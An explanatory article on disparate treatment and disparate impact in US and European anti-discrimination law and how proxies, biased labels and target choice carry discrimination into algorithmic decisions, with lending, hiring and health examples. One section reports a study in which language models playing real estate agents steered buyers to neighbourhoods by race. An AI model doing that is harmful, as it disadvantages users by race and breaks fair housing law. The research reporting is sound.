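# Disparate Treatment and Disparate Impact in Algorithmic Decisions

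## What are disparate treatment and disparate impact?

Disparate treatment and disparate impact are the two main forms of discrimination in United States law. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability that the law restricts as a basis for decisions. Disparate impact means an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group from a facially neutral practice, one that makes no reference to the group. An employer who refuses to hire women commits disparate treatment. An employer who hires only people over six feet tall, for work that shorter people could do equally well, may be liable for disparate impact even if the employer never considered how the rule would affect women.

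Both ideas developed in disputes over diploma requirements and paper tests, long before companies used software to choose employees or borrowers. Lawyers and computer scientists now apply them to algorithms, but the ideas don't always fit well. A computer program has no motives, which makes it hard to say what it does "because of" race. It can also use hundreds of facts about a person, many of which reveal a little about race or sex. And computer scientists use the two terms somewhat differently from lawyers, whose meanings came first.

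### Title VII and *Griggs*

Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, forbids employers from refusing to hire, dismissing or otherwise discriminating against anyone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin" (U.S. Code, *Unlawful employment practices*, 1995). The concept of disparate treatment comes from the words "because of".

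Plaintiffs usually prove disparate treatment by comparison, because direct evidence of motive is rare and the law allows an inference of motive from a difference in treatment. A guide for machine-learning researchers from the Stanford AI Lab takes an example from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII. An employer dismisses a Black employee under a rule that anyone charged with stealing company property loses their job. If the employer suspended white employees on the same charge instead of dismissing them, it has treated similar people differently, and race is the likely reason unless the employer can offer another. If it does, the employee can still try to show that the reason is a pretext.

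Congress did not define "discriminate" in Title VII, and the statute left open whether an employer could violate it through effects alone. According to *The Origins of Disparate Impact and How it Works*, by the civil rights advocacy group The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Southern companies that had openly discriminated against Black workers began to adopt written ability tests once Title VII became law. Congress had made an exception for professionally developed tests, provided that employers did not design, intend or use them to discriminate. In guidance issued in 1966 and 1970, the EEOC interpreted this exception to cover only tests that measured something relevant to the particular job.

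*Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) brought that position before the Supreme Court. All the Black employees at the company's Dan River plant in North Carolina worked in the Labor Department, where, according to EBSCO's *U.S. Supreme Court Bans Discrimination in Hiring*, the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job that white employees held in the other four departments. In 1955 the company began requiring a high school diploma for jobs above the lowest tier, and on the day Title VII took effect it added two aptitude tests. Black workers in the state had faced discrimination in schooling, and they held diplomas and passed the tests at much lower rates than white workers. Neither requirement had a demonstrated connection to job performance.

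A court might have inferred a discriminatory purpose from the dates, but the lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, as the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel notes in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The justices therefore had to decide whether an employer's good faith defeated the claim, and they held unanimously that it did not. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had directed the Act "to the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". Whatever its intent, an employer could keep a diploma rule that shut out Black workers only by showing business necessity, which meant a relationship to job performance, and Duke Power could not show that relationship.

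Lawyers still disagree about the purpose of disparate impact doctrine. The textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* describes two accounts. In one, the doctrine helps catch hidden intentional discrimination, since effects are easier to observe than motives. In the other, it serves distributive justice: employers should not perpetuate disadvantages caused by past injustice, such as poor schooling. *Griggs* supports both, because the employer adopted its requirements at a suspicious time and the Court considered unequal schooling. The choice between these accounts matters a good deal for algorithms, because a program can produce a large disparity even when no one intended to discriminate.

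### The Constitution and the 1991 amendment

Five years later, in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to apply the *Griggs* standard to constitutional claims. Two Black men whom the Washington, D.C., police had turned down challenged Test 21, a written test of vocabulary and reading on which recruits had to score at least 40 out of 80. Black candidates failed it at about four times the rate of white candidates. Title VII did not yet cover federal employees when the case began, so the men relied on the Fifth Amendment, which contains a guarantee of equal protection. The appeals court applied the *Griggs* standard, but the Supreme Court reversed. It held that the challenger must show a discriminatory purpose, and that an official act does not violate the Constitution merely because it burdens one race more than another.

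The Court reasoned that a white applicant who failed Test 21 could not complain of unequal protection, and it saw no reason why a Black applicant who failed could do so just because many other Black applicants had failed too. (*Griggs* had started from the group rather than the individual, which is why the two cases treat similar tests differently.) The justices also worried that a constitutional rule against unequal effects might invalidate a whole range of taxes, welfare rules and licensing requirements, which often weigh more heavily on the poor, and so on the average Black citizen. They thought any extension of the rule should come from legislatures.

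In constitutional cases, a judge may still infer discriminatory purpose from all the facts, including unequal effects. Some effects are very hard to explain innocently, such as the total absence of Black citizens from a county's juries. In *Davis*, however, the police had actively recruited Black officers, and 44% of new recruits since August 1969 were Black, which weighed against inferring such a purpose.

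A disparate impact claim must be based on a statute. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) lists age discrimination, lending and housing among the fields to which courts and agencies had extended the theory. Congress has expressly barred disparate impact claims under the law on genetic information.

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. It was responding to *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), in which the Supreme Court had left workers with the burden of persuading a judge that an employer's practice lacked a business justification. The Act moved that burden to the employer, but it does not allow business necessity as a defense to intentional discrimination. Workers can win damages if they prove disparate treatment, but not if they prove only disparate impact. The Supreme Court's definitions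 in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) follow the same division. The employer in that case committed disparate treatment because it feared liability for disparate impact.

In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional, though private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII, according to an employment lawyer in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*.

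### The three steps of an impact claim

Under the 1991 text, a claim has three steps, and the burden of proof shifts to the other party at each. The Congressional Research Service illustrates the steps with a stockroom whose owner hires only people at least six feet tall.

1. **Disparity.** The applicants must identify a particular practice and show that it causes a disparate impact. The height rule excludes far more women than men, so this is easy here. In general the comparison is with people who are qualified and available for the job, and the difference must be larger than chance would plausibly produce. Where nobody can separate the elements of a decision process for analysis, the statute lets a court examine the whole process as one practice.
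2. **Business necessity.** The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The stockroom owner might prove that workers have to reach the top shelves.
3. **Less discriminatory alternative.** Even if the owner proves that, the applicants win if they can point to another practice that would meet the same need with a smaller disparity and the owner refuses to adopt it. Step stools might do.

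According to *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a disparity is unlawful only if it is unjustified and avoidable. Claimants often fail to show that it was avoidable because they know too little about how the business works to propose an alternative. Discrimination claims of every kind are hard to win. The chapter cites figures from the legal scholar Katie Eyer showing that, of every 100 plaintiffs who litigate to a conclusion without settling or withdrawing, four obtain any relief.

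### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

European law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (Council of the European Union, 2000), which covers racial and ethnic origin, defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on those grounds. Indirect discrimination occurs where an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, equates direct discrimination with disparate treatment and indirect discrimination with disparate impact.

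UK law uses the same two categories, called direct and indirect discrimination. Under section 13 of the *Equality Act 2010*, a person discriminates directly by treating someone less favourably than others "because of a protected characteristic". Section 19 covers indirect discrimination, in which a neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025, *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*).

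The British terms are close to the American ones but not identical, and the clearest difference concerns intention. American courts and agencies describe disparate treatment as intentional discrimination. British courts ask whether the protected characteristic was the reason for the treatment, whatever the motive of the person responsible. They have found direct sex discrimination, for example, in the use of the statutory retirement age as a criterion, because that age was different for men and women. The difference matters less in many disputes, since an American claimant can prove intent simply by comparing how the employer treated two people. It matters more when the decision comes from software that nobody designed with any group in mind. Sargeant and Magnusson argue that direct discrimination by algorithm is therefore more likely in the UK than the American literature would lead a developer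 to expect.

### Models, training data and a lending example

An early case illustrates most of the machine learning terms needed here. In the 1980s, a British medical school used a computer program to select students. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius, the program learned from the files of earlier years, when staff had made the choices by hand. Those files were its *training data*, the past cases from which a program learns. Each fact about an applicant was a *feature*, and the outcome of each past case, admitted or rejected, was its *label*. The program used these features and labels to derive a *model*, a procedure that turns the features of a new case into a prediction. A model that sorts cases into categories, as this one did, is a *classifier*. The staff had been biased against women and against people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced that bias.

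A *proxy* is a feature, or combination of features, that carries information about a protected attribute. A postal code, for example, is a proxy for ethnicity where different ethnic groups tend to live in different districts.

To compare the two forms of discrimination, suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. The groups differ in a protected attribute, such as race, and live mostly in different parts of town.

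| | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Group B | 100 | 400 | 500 |

Under Rule 1, the lender sets a higher credit-score threshold for group B than for group A, say 650 instead of 600. It then approves an applicant from A who scores 620 and refuses an applicant from B with the same score. This is disparate treatment, even if the lender approves the same share of each group. If 300 of the 500 applicants in each group met their own threshold, the approval rate would be 60% for both, but the B applicant with 620 would still have been refused for being in group B. Congress banned this practice in hiring in 1991, when it prohibited different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests.

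Rule 2 does not use group membership and approves every applicant who lives in the north. It approves 400 of the 500 applicants in A (80%) and 100 of the 500 in B (20%). If the lender adopted the rule without considering group, the result illustrates the disparity with which a disparate impact claim begins.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers loans, not Title VII, but impact claims under the various statutes have generally followed much the same three steps. Applicants from group B would start by citing the 80% and 20% figures. The lender would reply that using location serves a legitimate purpose, perhaps because borrowers in the north repay more reliably. The applicants would then look for a substitute, such as income and repayment history, that predicted repayment as well as the address did and led to more approvals for group B.

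Scholars disagree about how hard the middle step is for the owner of a real model. In employment cases, data showing that a selection procedure predicts job performance can satisfy it, and machine learning is a technique for finding whatever predicts an outcome. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* reports that the scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst have suggested the bar is therefore very low. The law professor Pauline Kim reads the text of Title VII as strong enough to reach discriminatory models and blames the doctrine that courts have built around it. That doctrine requires claimants to name the specific practice that caused the disparity, which made sense for a written test. It is unclear what they should name when a model has several hundred features. Group B's lawyers don't have this problem with Rule 2, because it uses only one feature.

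### Where technical usage departs from the law

Computer scientists often reduce the pair to two properties that they can check by machine. Disparate treatment becomes "the model uses the protected attribute", and disparate impact becomes "the groups get unequal outcomes". The matching conditions are *treatment parity*, under which the model does not take the protected attribute as an input, and *impact parity*, under which groups receive the favourable outcome at equal or nearly equal rates. In symbols, strict impact parity for the lender requires

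P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B).

Rule 1 violates treatment parity, while Rule 2 satisfies it but violates impact parity by 60 percentage points. These definitions are appealing because a developer can test for both in an afternoon without legal advice. But they differ from the law in two ways that matter in practice.

Deliberate use of a proxy is disparate treatment in law, even though the model does not use the protected attribute itself. If the lender knew where group B lived and chose Rule 2 to keep its members out, the rule's neutral wording would not be a defense. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the postal code as an example of how a firm could discriminate on purpose through an algorithm. The Office of Legal Counsel, which opposes disparate impact liability, likewise treats a neutral act with a racial purpose as intentional discrimination. The same code, producing the same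 decisions for the same 1,000 people, can therefore be a case of disparate treatment or disparate impact depending on why the lender adopted it, and a developer cannot tell which from the inputs and outputs alone.

The Congressional Research Service points out that courts also do not impose liability for a statistical disparity alone. The lender's 80% and 20% figures would get group B's applicants through only the first step. Sargeant and Magnusson, writing from a British perspective, criticize most work on algorithmic fairness for considering mainly or only whether a model's outputs differ between groups. They write that a court would also ask whether the difference in outputs reflects a real difference between the groups and whether the decision-maker can justify it. UK law, for instance, allows financial firms to use age as a risk factor in pricing.

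The narrow reading of disparate treatment has shaped what developers do. Sargeant and Magnusson blame the American focus on inputs for the common advice in computer science to delete protected attributes from the data. Deleting them does not protect a firm from a direct discrimination claim in the UK. It would not help group B under Rule 2 either, because Rule 2 contains no protected attribute.

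## Why does discrimination persist when the protected attribute is removed?

In the lending example, a person wrote Rule 2, which approved everyone in the north. The more common worry about machine learning is that a model will learn such a rule without anyone proposing it. For example, a developer might delete the column for race, train a model on the remaining columns, and find that it still favours one race over another.

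Computer scientists call removing the protected attribute *fairness through unawareness*. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) argues that most of the remaining data are also biased. For example, a parole model that ignores ethnicity may still use the number of previous offences, which can reflect racial bias in past policing. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) describes several other causes of discrimination, some of which don't require the model to infer anyone's race.

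### Redundant encoding

Redundant encoding occurs when the remaining features together reveal the protected attribute after a developer has removed it. In the lending example, region alone nearly does this. Guessing "group A" for every northerner and "group B" for every southerner would be correct for 800 of the 1,000 applicants.

Most features are weaker than that, but they add up. Suppose that each of several yes-or-no features, such as having a certain kind of phone contract, matches group membership 70% of the time. Suppose also that the features err independently, so that a mismatch on one says nothing about the next. A majority vote of three features is right if all three match or if exactly two do:

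0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three independent features each predict the protected attribute correctly 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is correct 78.4% of the time. Five such features reach 83.7%, and nine reach 90.1%. Real features are rarely independent, and three that all derive from a person's address may reveal little more than one of them. But a commercial model may have hundreds of features, and training can give more weight to the more informative ones, whereas a majority vote weights them all equally.

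Removing proxies along with the protected attribute is difficult. *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019) points out that accurate decisions often depend on facts that correlate with a protected attribute, and that no obvious threshold marks a correlation as too high. The company Evolv faced this problem when it built a tool to predict which employees would soon quit and found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the EEOC in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* that Evolv dropped the feature because segregated housing could make distance a proxy for race. Other companies continued to use it.

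Removing the protected attribute leaves other features that, in combination, can act as a proxy for it. Cofone's *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* concludes that blocking information about protected categories will rarely protect the people in them, because other information takes its place. A developer can check how much information about the group remains by trying to predict group membership from the other features, a test that belongs with measuring disparate impact. Whether the law treats reliance on a proxy as disparate treatment is a separate question.

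### How biased labels give a proxy its weight

Training gives weight to a feature only if the feature helps to predict the label, so a model uses information about the group only if knowing the group improves the prediction. Biased labels are one reason it would.

Suppose that 300 of the 500 applicants in each group are creditworthy, and that this proportion is the same in both districts. In the past, the lender's staff approved every creditworthy applicant from group A but only half of those from group B. The lender now deletes the group column and trains a model on the staff's decisions, with district as its only feature.

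| | Approved, group A | Approved, group B | Approved, total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 240 of 400 | 30 of 100 | 270 of 500 | 54% |
| South | 60 of 100 | 120 of 400 | 180 of 500 | 36% |

The model predicts a 54% chance of approval for a northerner and 36% for a southerner. If the lender approves everyone whose predicted chance is above 50%, the model reproduces Rule 2 and widens the disparity. The staff approved 60% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 30 percentage points. The model approves 80% and 20%, a gap of 60 points.

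Better features reduce the problem but don't remove it. If the lender also had a perfect record of who was creditworthy, the model would predict a 90% chance of approval for each creditworthy northerner and a 60% chance for each creditworthy southerner. Both figures are above 50%, so every creditworthy applicant would get a loan if the lender had enough money. But if the lender could afford only 300 loans and started with the highest predictions, 240 would go to group A and 60 to group B.

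Discrimination can also persist through hiring data. Barocas and Selbst describe an employer that has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges. A model trained on those decisions can learn to reject graduates of the same colleges, because training treats the old decisions as correct answers. Performance reviews are also biased labels if managers gave disabled employees lower ratings for equally good work.

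### Targets, samples and coarse features

In the example above, the district mattered only because it indicated the applicant's group. In both districts, the staff had approved 60% of applicants from group A and 30% from group B. A disparity can also arise when a feature gets its weight because it predicts the outcome in its own right. The features still carry some information about the group, because a model can approve two groups at different rates only if its features have different distributions in the two groups.

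Discrimination can persist through the choice of target, which is the outcome the model is trained to predict. An employer who wants a model to find "good" employees has to define "good" by something measurable, and reasonable people will choose different measures. If the employer counts overtime hours, the model will favour people without small children to look after, which in many workplaces means more men than women. This disparity can arise even if every record is accurate and every prediction is sound, because it comes from the decision to count overtime.

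Unrepresentative samples can cause discrimination even without a proxy for the protected attribute, because training usually looks for the pattern that makes the fewest errors overall. Consider a company whose records cover 950 younger employees and 50 older ones. A model that judges 90% of the younger employees correctly and only half of the older ones is still right 88% of the time. Barocas and Selbst describe older employees who excel at a job but have different credentials from their younger colleagues. With so few of them in the data, the model is unlikely to learn which of their qualities matter. The shortage of examples may itself be the result of earlier discrimination in hiring.

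Features can also be too coarse. Employers often give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's college, which may reveal little about skill at the job. Skilled and unskilled applicants who did not attend a famous college then look the same on paper, and members of some protected groups are less likely to have attended one. More detailed information would identify the skilled applicants, but unlike the name of a college, it costs money to obtain.

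In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that widely used American consumer credit scores were less accurate indicators of default risk for groups that lenders had historically under-served. The main reason was that these groups' credit reports contained too little information, as when someone has borrowed only once or twice. A model with so little data tends to give reliable and unreliable borrowers similar scores, which disadvantages the reliable ones. Blattner and Nelson also found that leaving the protected attribute out of the scoring model was not the main cause, so putting it back would do little for these borrowers.

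### A health algorithm that predicted cost

American hospitals provide a well-documented case of a badly chosen target. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that selected patients with complex needs for extra care. By industry estimates, health systems applied such tools to about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score qualified automatically, and doctors decided whether to enroll those between the 55th and 97th.

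Outside researchers rarely see how a commercial model works. Here they had its inputs, its scores, its target and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The inputs came from insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. The target was each patient's total medical cost in the following year.

The program worked well for both groups when judged by cost. Obermeyer and colleagues found that at the median risk score, Black patients went on to incur $5,147 in costs and white patients $4,995. But the program did not work well for both groups when judged by health, because Black patients at the threshold for automatic selection had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

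Both results can be true because Black patients with the same number of chronic illnesses cost $1,801 a year less. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the study looked to other explanations, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, and relations between patients and doctors. If a group gets less care than it needs, an accurate prediction of its costs will underestimate its needs. Putting race back into the program would probably have changed little, since the scores already predicted cost about equally well for both groups. (The study calls cost a "proxy" for health, but in that sense the word means a stand-in for the target, not a feature that reveals race.)

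The researchers simulated a fairer selection to estimate how many patients had been unfairly passed over. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A second experiment better shows what a developer could achieve by changing the label. The researchers trained new models in the same way, all without race, to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was less useful for controlling spending, because its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model's group.

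Doctors corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on more than 3.5 million patients and confirmed the bias, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers worked. The manufacturer and the researchers together tried a label combining predicted cost with predicted health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives the figure as 84%.

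### Machine learning in mortgage lending

The health program used a poor target. In *Predictably unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the target stays the same and only the statistical method improves. They predicted default on US mortgages with logistic regression, a traditional model, and with more flexible machine learning models. The machine learning models gave about 65% of white and Asian borrowers a lower predicted risk than logistic regression did, compared with only about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

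Redundant encoding could explain this result, because a flexible model is better at inferring race from a combination of other facts, which the study calls *triangulation*. But flexibility can also produce a disparity without inferring race. Suppose default risk climbs steeply once income falls below a certain level. A model that can only fit a straight line will understate the risk of the poorest borrowers, and a model that can fit the curve will correct the error. Any group with a larger share of poor borrowers then does worse on average, even if nothing in the data reveals who belongs to it.

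Fuster and colleagues put the new predictions into a simple model of a competitive credit market to estimate their effect on interest rates. In the model, machine learning increased the disparity in rates both between and within groups, mostly because of its greater flexibility. These simulated rates show what lenders might charge after adopting the technology, not what borrowers paid.

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) summarises a 2022 study of actual loans, in which Bartlett and colleagues found that fintech lenders still charged Latino and Black borrowers higher rates, though the disparities were smaller than at traditional lenders. This is compatible with the simulation by Fuster and colleagues, which compared an old statistical model with a new one, whereas Bartlett and colleagues compared two kinds of lender. Traditional lenders may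 have loan officers who add biases of their own.

### Place names in language models

Language models now help people look for homes, and their training text is full of associations between places and groups of people. Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, tested seven models for racial steering, which means directing buyers of different races to different neighbourhoods. The US Fair Housing Act forbids it. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Llama 3.1, which had all been superseded by newer versions when the study appeared in June 2026.

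The test had each model act as a real estate agent in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York and recommend five zip codes to a buyer from out of state. The prompt described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or white, or did not mention race. Some prompts included no further details, some added one of four sets of preferences, such as a yard or a short commute, and some added both a set of preferences and an instruction to infer the buyer's priorities. With 20 runs of each combination, the test produced 2,880 responses per model and 20,160 in all.

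Samad and colleagues then measured whether a model recommended a zip code more often to buyers of a given race if more people of that race lived there. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. For Black buyers in Los Angeles with no stated preferences, the correlation was 0.90 for Mistral Large, 0.60 for GPT-4o and 0.57 for Claude. In each of the other cities, only one model showed a significant correlation for Black buyers under the same prompt.

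The pattern often changed with the buyer's preferences. In one set, a family wanted four bedrooms, good schools and a safe area. In Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude directed Black buyers with these preferences to majority-Black zip codes on the South Side, many of which scored poorly on an index of income, employment and similar measures. They mostly recommended the North Side to buyers with the same preferences who were white or Hispanic, or whose race the prompt didn't mention. In Houston, some models instead steered Black and Hispanic buyers away from areas where their own group was concentrated.

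Steering was far from universal. Seven models, three groups, four cities and three kinds of prompt give 252 possible same-race correlations. The published results list 63 as statistically significant, 50 towards the buyer's own group and 13 away from it. Chance alone would produce about 13 significant results at the usual 5% level, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, though any single weak correlation might be.

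The prompts stated the buyer's race, so the study did not test the effect of removing it. It does show that the models had linked particular zip codes with racial groups, because otherwise changing the race in the prompt could not have shifted the recommendations in this way. Such a link can also work in reverse, so a model that receives an applicant's zip code but not their race still has some information about race. Whether it would use that information is a separate question. Samad and colleagues note that real users more often reveal their race indirectly, or through a profile the system has stored, and they leave those cases to later research.

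### Real differences in the predicted outcome

Groups may also differ in the outcome the model predicts. If applicants from group B default more often, an accurate model will approve fewer of them. Barocas and Selbst distinguish models that discriminate because they are "not good enough" from models that are "too good", which accurately reflect an unequal distribution of some trait that the employer has reason to want. They think disparate impact doctrine works better against the inaccurate models.

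In a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues report that US mortgage lenders reject Black and Hispanic applicants substantially more often than white and Asian applicants. They compare these denial rates with each group's default rates, because denial rates alone cannot show whether lenders apply the same standard to everyone.

One way to test whether a feature is only a proxy for the group is to check whether it still predicts the outcome within each group. In the example with biased labels, the district predicted nothing within A or within B, so it must have been a proxy. If northerners in both groups repaid more often than southerners, the district would also hold some information about repayment.

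That check is reliable only if the label is, so the lender also needs a label that past bias has not distorted. Actual repayment is a better label than loan officers' past decisions, just as illness was better than cost in the hospital study. But a lender observes repayment only among the people it approved. To learn about the others, it would have to lend to some applicants the model would refuse, preferably chosen at random. If they repaid as often as approved applicants with similar finances, the model had been underestimating them.

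A lender can test whether poor information contributes to a disparity by collecting fuller records for people with short credit histories, such as their rent payments. If the disparity shrinks, part of it came from missing information and not from a difference in risk. Retraining the model on another reasonable target, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, shows how much of the disparity depends on the choice of target.

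Even a real difference between groups may result from discrimination. Kusner and Loftus describe a disabled person who has trouble repaying a loan because employers have refused to hire people with disabilities. The higher risk of default is real and the lender did not cause it, but it still results from discrimination. A lender cannot tell from repayment records how much of a difference arose this way, because several causal explanations can fit the same data equally well. Kusner and Loftus therefore recommend adding experiments and expert knowledge about how the inequality arose.

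## Is reliance on a proxy disparate treatment or disparate impact?

In the United States, the answer depends mostly on why the decision-maker used the proxy. A lender who chooses a proxy in order to exclude a protected group commits disparate treatment. If a lender's model learned to use the same proxy because it improved predictions, the usual claim is disparate impact. British and European courts also consider how closely the proxy matches the group, and they can find unintentional direct discrimination if the match is close enough.

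The label determines which defenses are available. A firm can often justify an indirect effect by pointing to a legitimate business purpose, but it can rarely justify direct discrimination in Europe, and in the US business necessity is not a defense to intentional discrimination in employment.

### Deliberate and unwitting use

The standard example of deliberate proxy use is redlining, in which American financial firms refused to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, classify it as intentional discrimination because the firms used location to exclude Black customers covertly. The Supreme Court restated the principle that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly" in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which struck down race-based college admissions. Fagan (2025),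 in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, gives the example of a college that wants fewer East Asian students. If the combination of high test scores and many hours of volunteering correlates with being East Asian, the college may not mark it down to keep those students out.

Software makes deliberate discrimination by proxy easier to hide. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, imagine a company that finds a group of people who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987. In their example, 90% of the group has dark skin. The company could reject the whole group without using any condition that looked racial.

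A lender who trains a model only to predict repayment has no discriminatory purpose. The case is harder if the lender discovers after deploying the model that one of its features is a proxy for race, and keeps the feature anyway. Knowledge alone does not prove intent in American law. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a policy favouring veterans even though at least 98% of the veterans in the relevant population were men. The Court reasoned that a discriminatory purpose meant adopting the policy because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it.

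Fagan thinks a court could still infer intent if the lender knows that a feature is a near-perfect substitute for race and that other features would work equally well. But relying too much on knowledge is risky. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) cites a warning from the legal scholars James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich that such a test would discourage employers from examining their own models.

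### Proxy discrimination as a kind of impact

Prince and Schwarcz treat unwitting proxy discrimination as a subset of disparate impact. In their account, it occurs only when a facially neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group and the practice's usefulness to the decision-maker comes at least partly from its link to that group. The second condition excludes features that merely happen to correlate with a protected attribute.

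Their main example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a particular Facebook group. The group campaigns to give African Americans better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Its members are relatively likely to have a family history of those cancers. Membership is a proxy for genetic information because it would probably stop predicting claims if the insurer added each customer's genetic risk to the model.

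The higher price would also fall disproportionately on Black customers, but Prince and Schwarcz would probably not call this proxy discrimination by race. Membership would predict claims just as well in a model that already included race, so its predictive value does not come from its correlation with race. The same feature can be a proxy for one protected attribute and only a correlate of another.

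Prince and Schwarcz consider unwitting proxy discrimination almost inevitable when the law forbids using a trait that predicts the outcome and no other data capture the same information more directly. Like Barocas and Selbst, they expect disparate impact law to do little about it, since a firm can usually show business necessity. Their alternatives include allowing only approved factors and requiring statistical methods that isolate what the permitted features predict on their own.

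### Association, effect and intention

Tschantz compared the definitions of "proxy" in earlier research and found that they rely variously on statistical association, causal effect and intention.

On the broadest definition, a feature is a proxy for race if it helps to predict race. Whether it does can depend on the population. Tschantz imagines a feature that is uncorrelated with race worldwide, strongly correlated in the United States, uncorrelated in Georgia and strongly correlated in Atlanta. A definition based only on association is also too broad. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant correlates with race, but a doctor uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia because the variant causes the disease. Tschantz finds it odd to call the test a proxy for race, however strong the correlation.

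A narrower definition also requires a causal effect, meaning that changing the feature must change the model's prediction. This definition too has several versions. Suppose a model adds two features together, and in real life any rise in the first causes an equal fall in the second. Changing only the first feature would change the prediction, but if the second changed with it, as it would in real life, the prediction would stay the same. Researchers who hold the other inputs fixed would therefore say the model uses the first feature, while those who let the inputs change together would say it doesn't.

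A feature that correlates with race can affect the prediction for reasons other than that correlation, as the sickle-cell test shows. Prince and Schwarcz's definition requires the correlation to be the reason for the effect. To test for this, Tschantz suggests that an auditor train models on some data sets where the feature correlates with race and on others where the auditor has removed the correlation. If only the models trained on data with the correlation use the feature, the correlation probably explains its use. But an auditor can remove a correlation in many ways, and the choice can determine the result.

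Some authors reserve the term for people who select one group to reach another. Intention and effect don't always occur together, since a bigot may choose a proxy that fails to exclude anyone and a model may exclude a group by accident. Tschantz reads most of the literature as treating intention as an aggravating factor, not a requirement. He does not choose a single correct definition, but thinks the term fits better when more of these relationships hold and when they hold more strongly.

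### *James v Eastleigh* and exact proxies

Under British law, a court can find direct discrimination through a proxy without any evidence of intent. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of pensionable age use its swimming pools for free. The state pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mr James, aged 61, had to pay 75p, while his wife, also 61, got in free.

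The Court of Appeal looked at the council's reasons and rejected his claim because the council had only wanted to help pensioners. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, reversed the decision. According to the case summary *Result Decides Discrimination not Motive*, the Lords considered "pensionable age" a convenient shorthand for 60 in a woman and 65 in a man, no different from writing out the two ages. They asked whether Mr James would have received the same treatment but for his sex. A woman of 61 swam for free, so he had suffered direct discrimination, regardless of the council's good motive.

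Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that British judges applying the case have since required an "exact correspondence". This means that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected characteristic, though the criterion need not disadvantage everyone who has it. The pool's policy disadvantaged no women, and the only men it disadvantaged were those aged 60 to 64.

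This requirement defeated the claim in *Lee v Ashers* (2018), in which a bakery refused to make a cake with a slogan supporting gay marriage. A lower court had treated support for gay marriage as inseparable from sexual orientation. The Supreme Court disagreed because many heterosexual people support gay marriage and some gay people oppose it, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Conscience and cake* (2018) explains.

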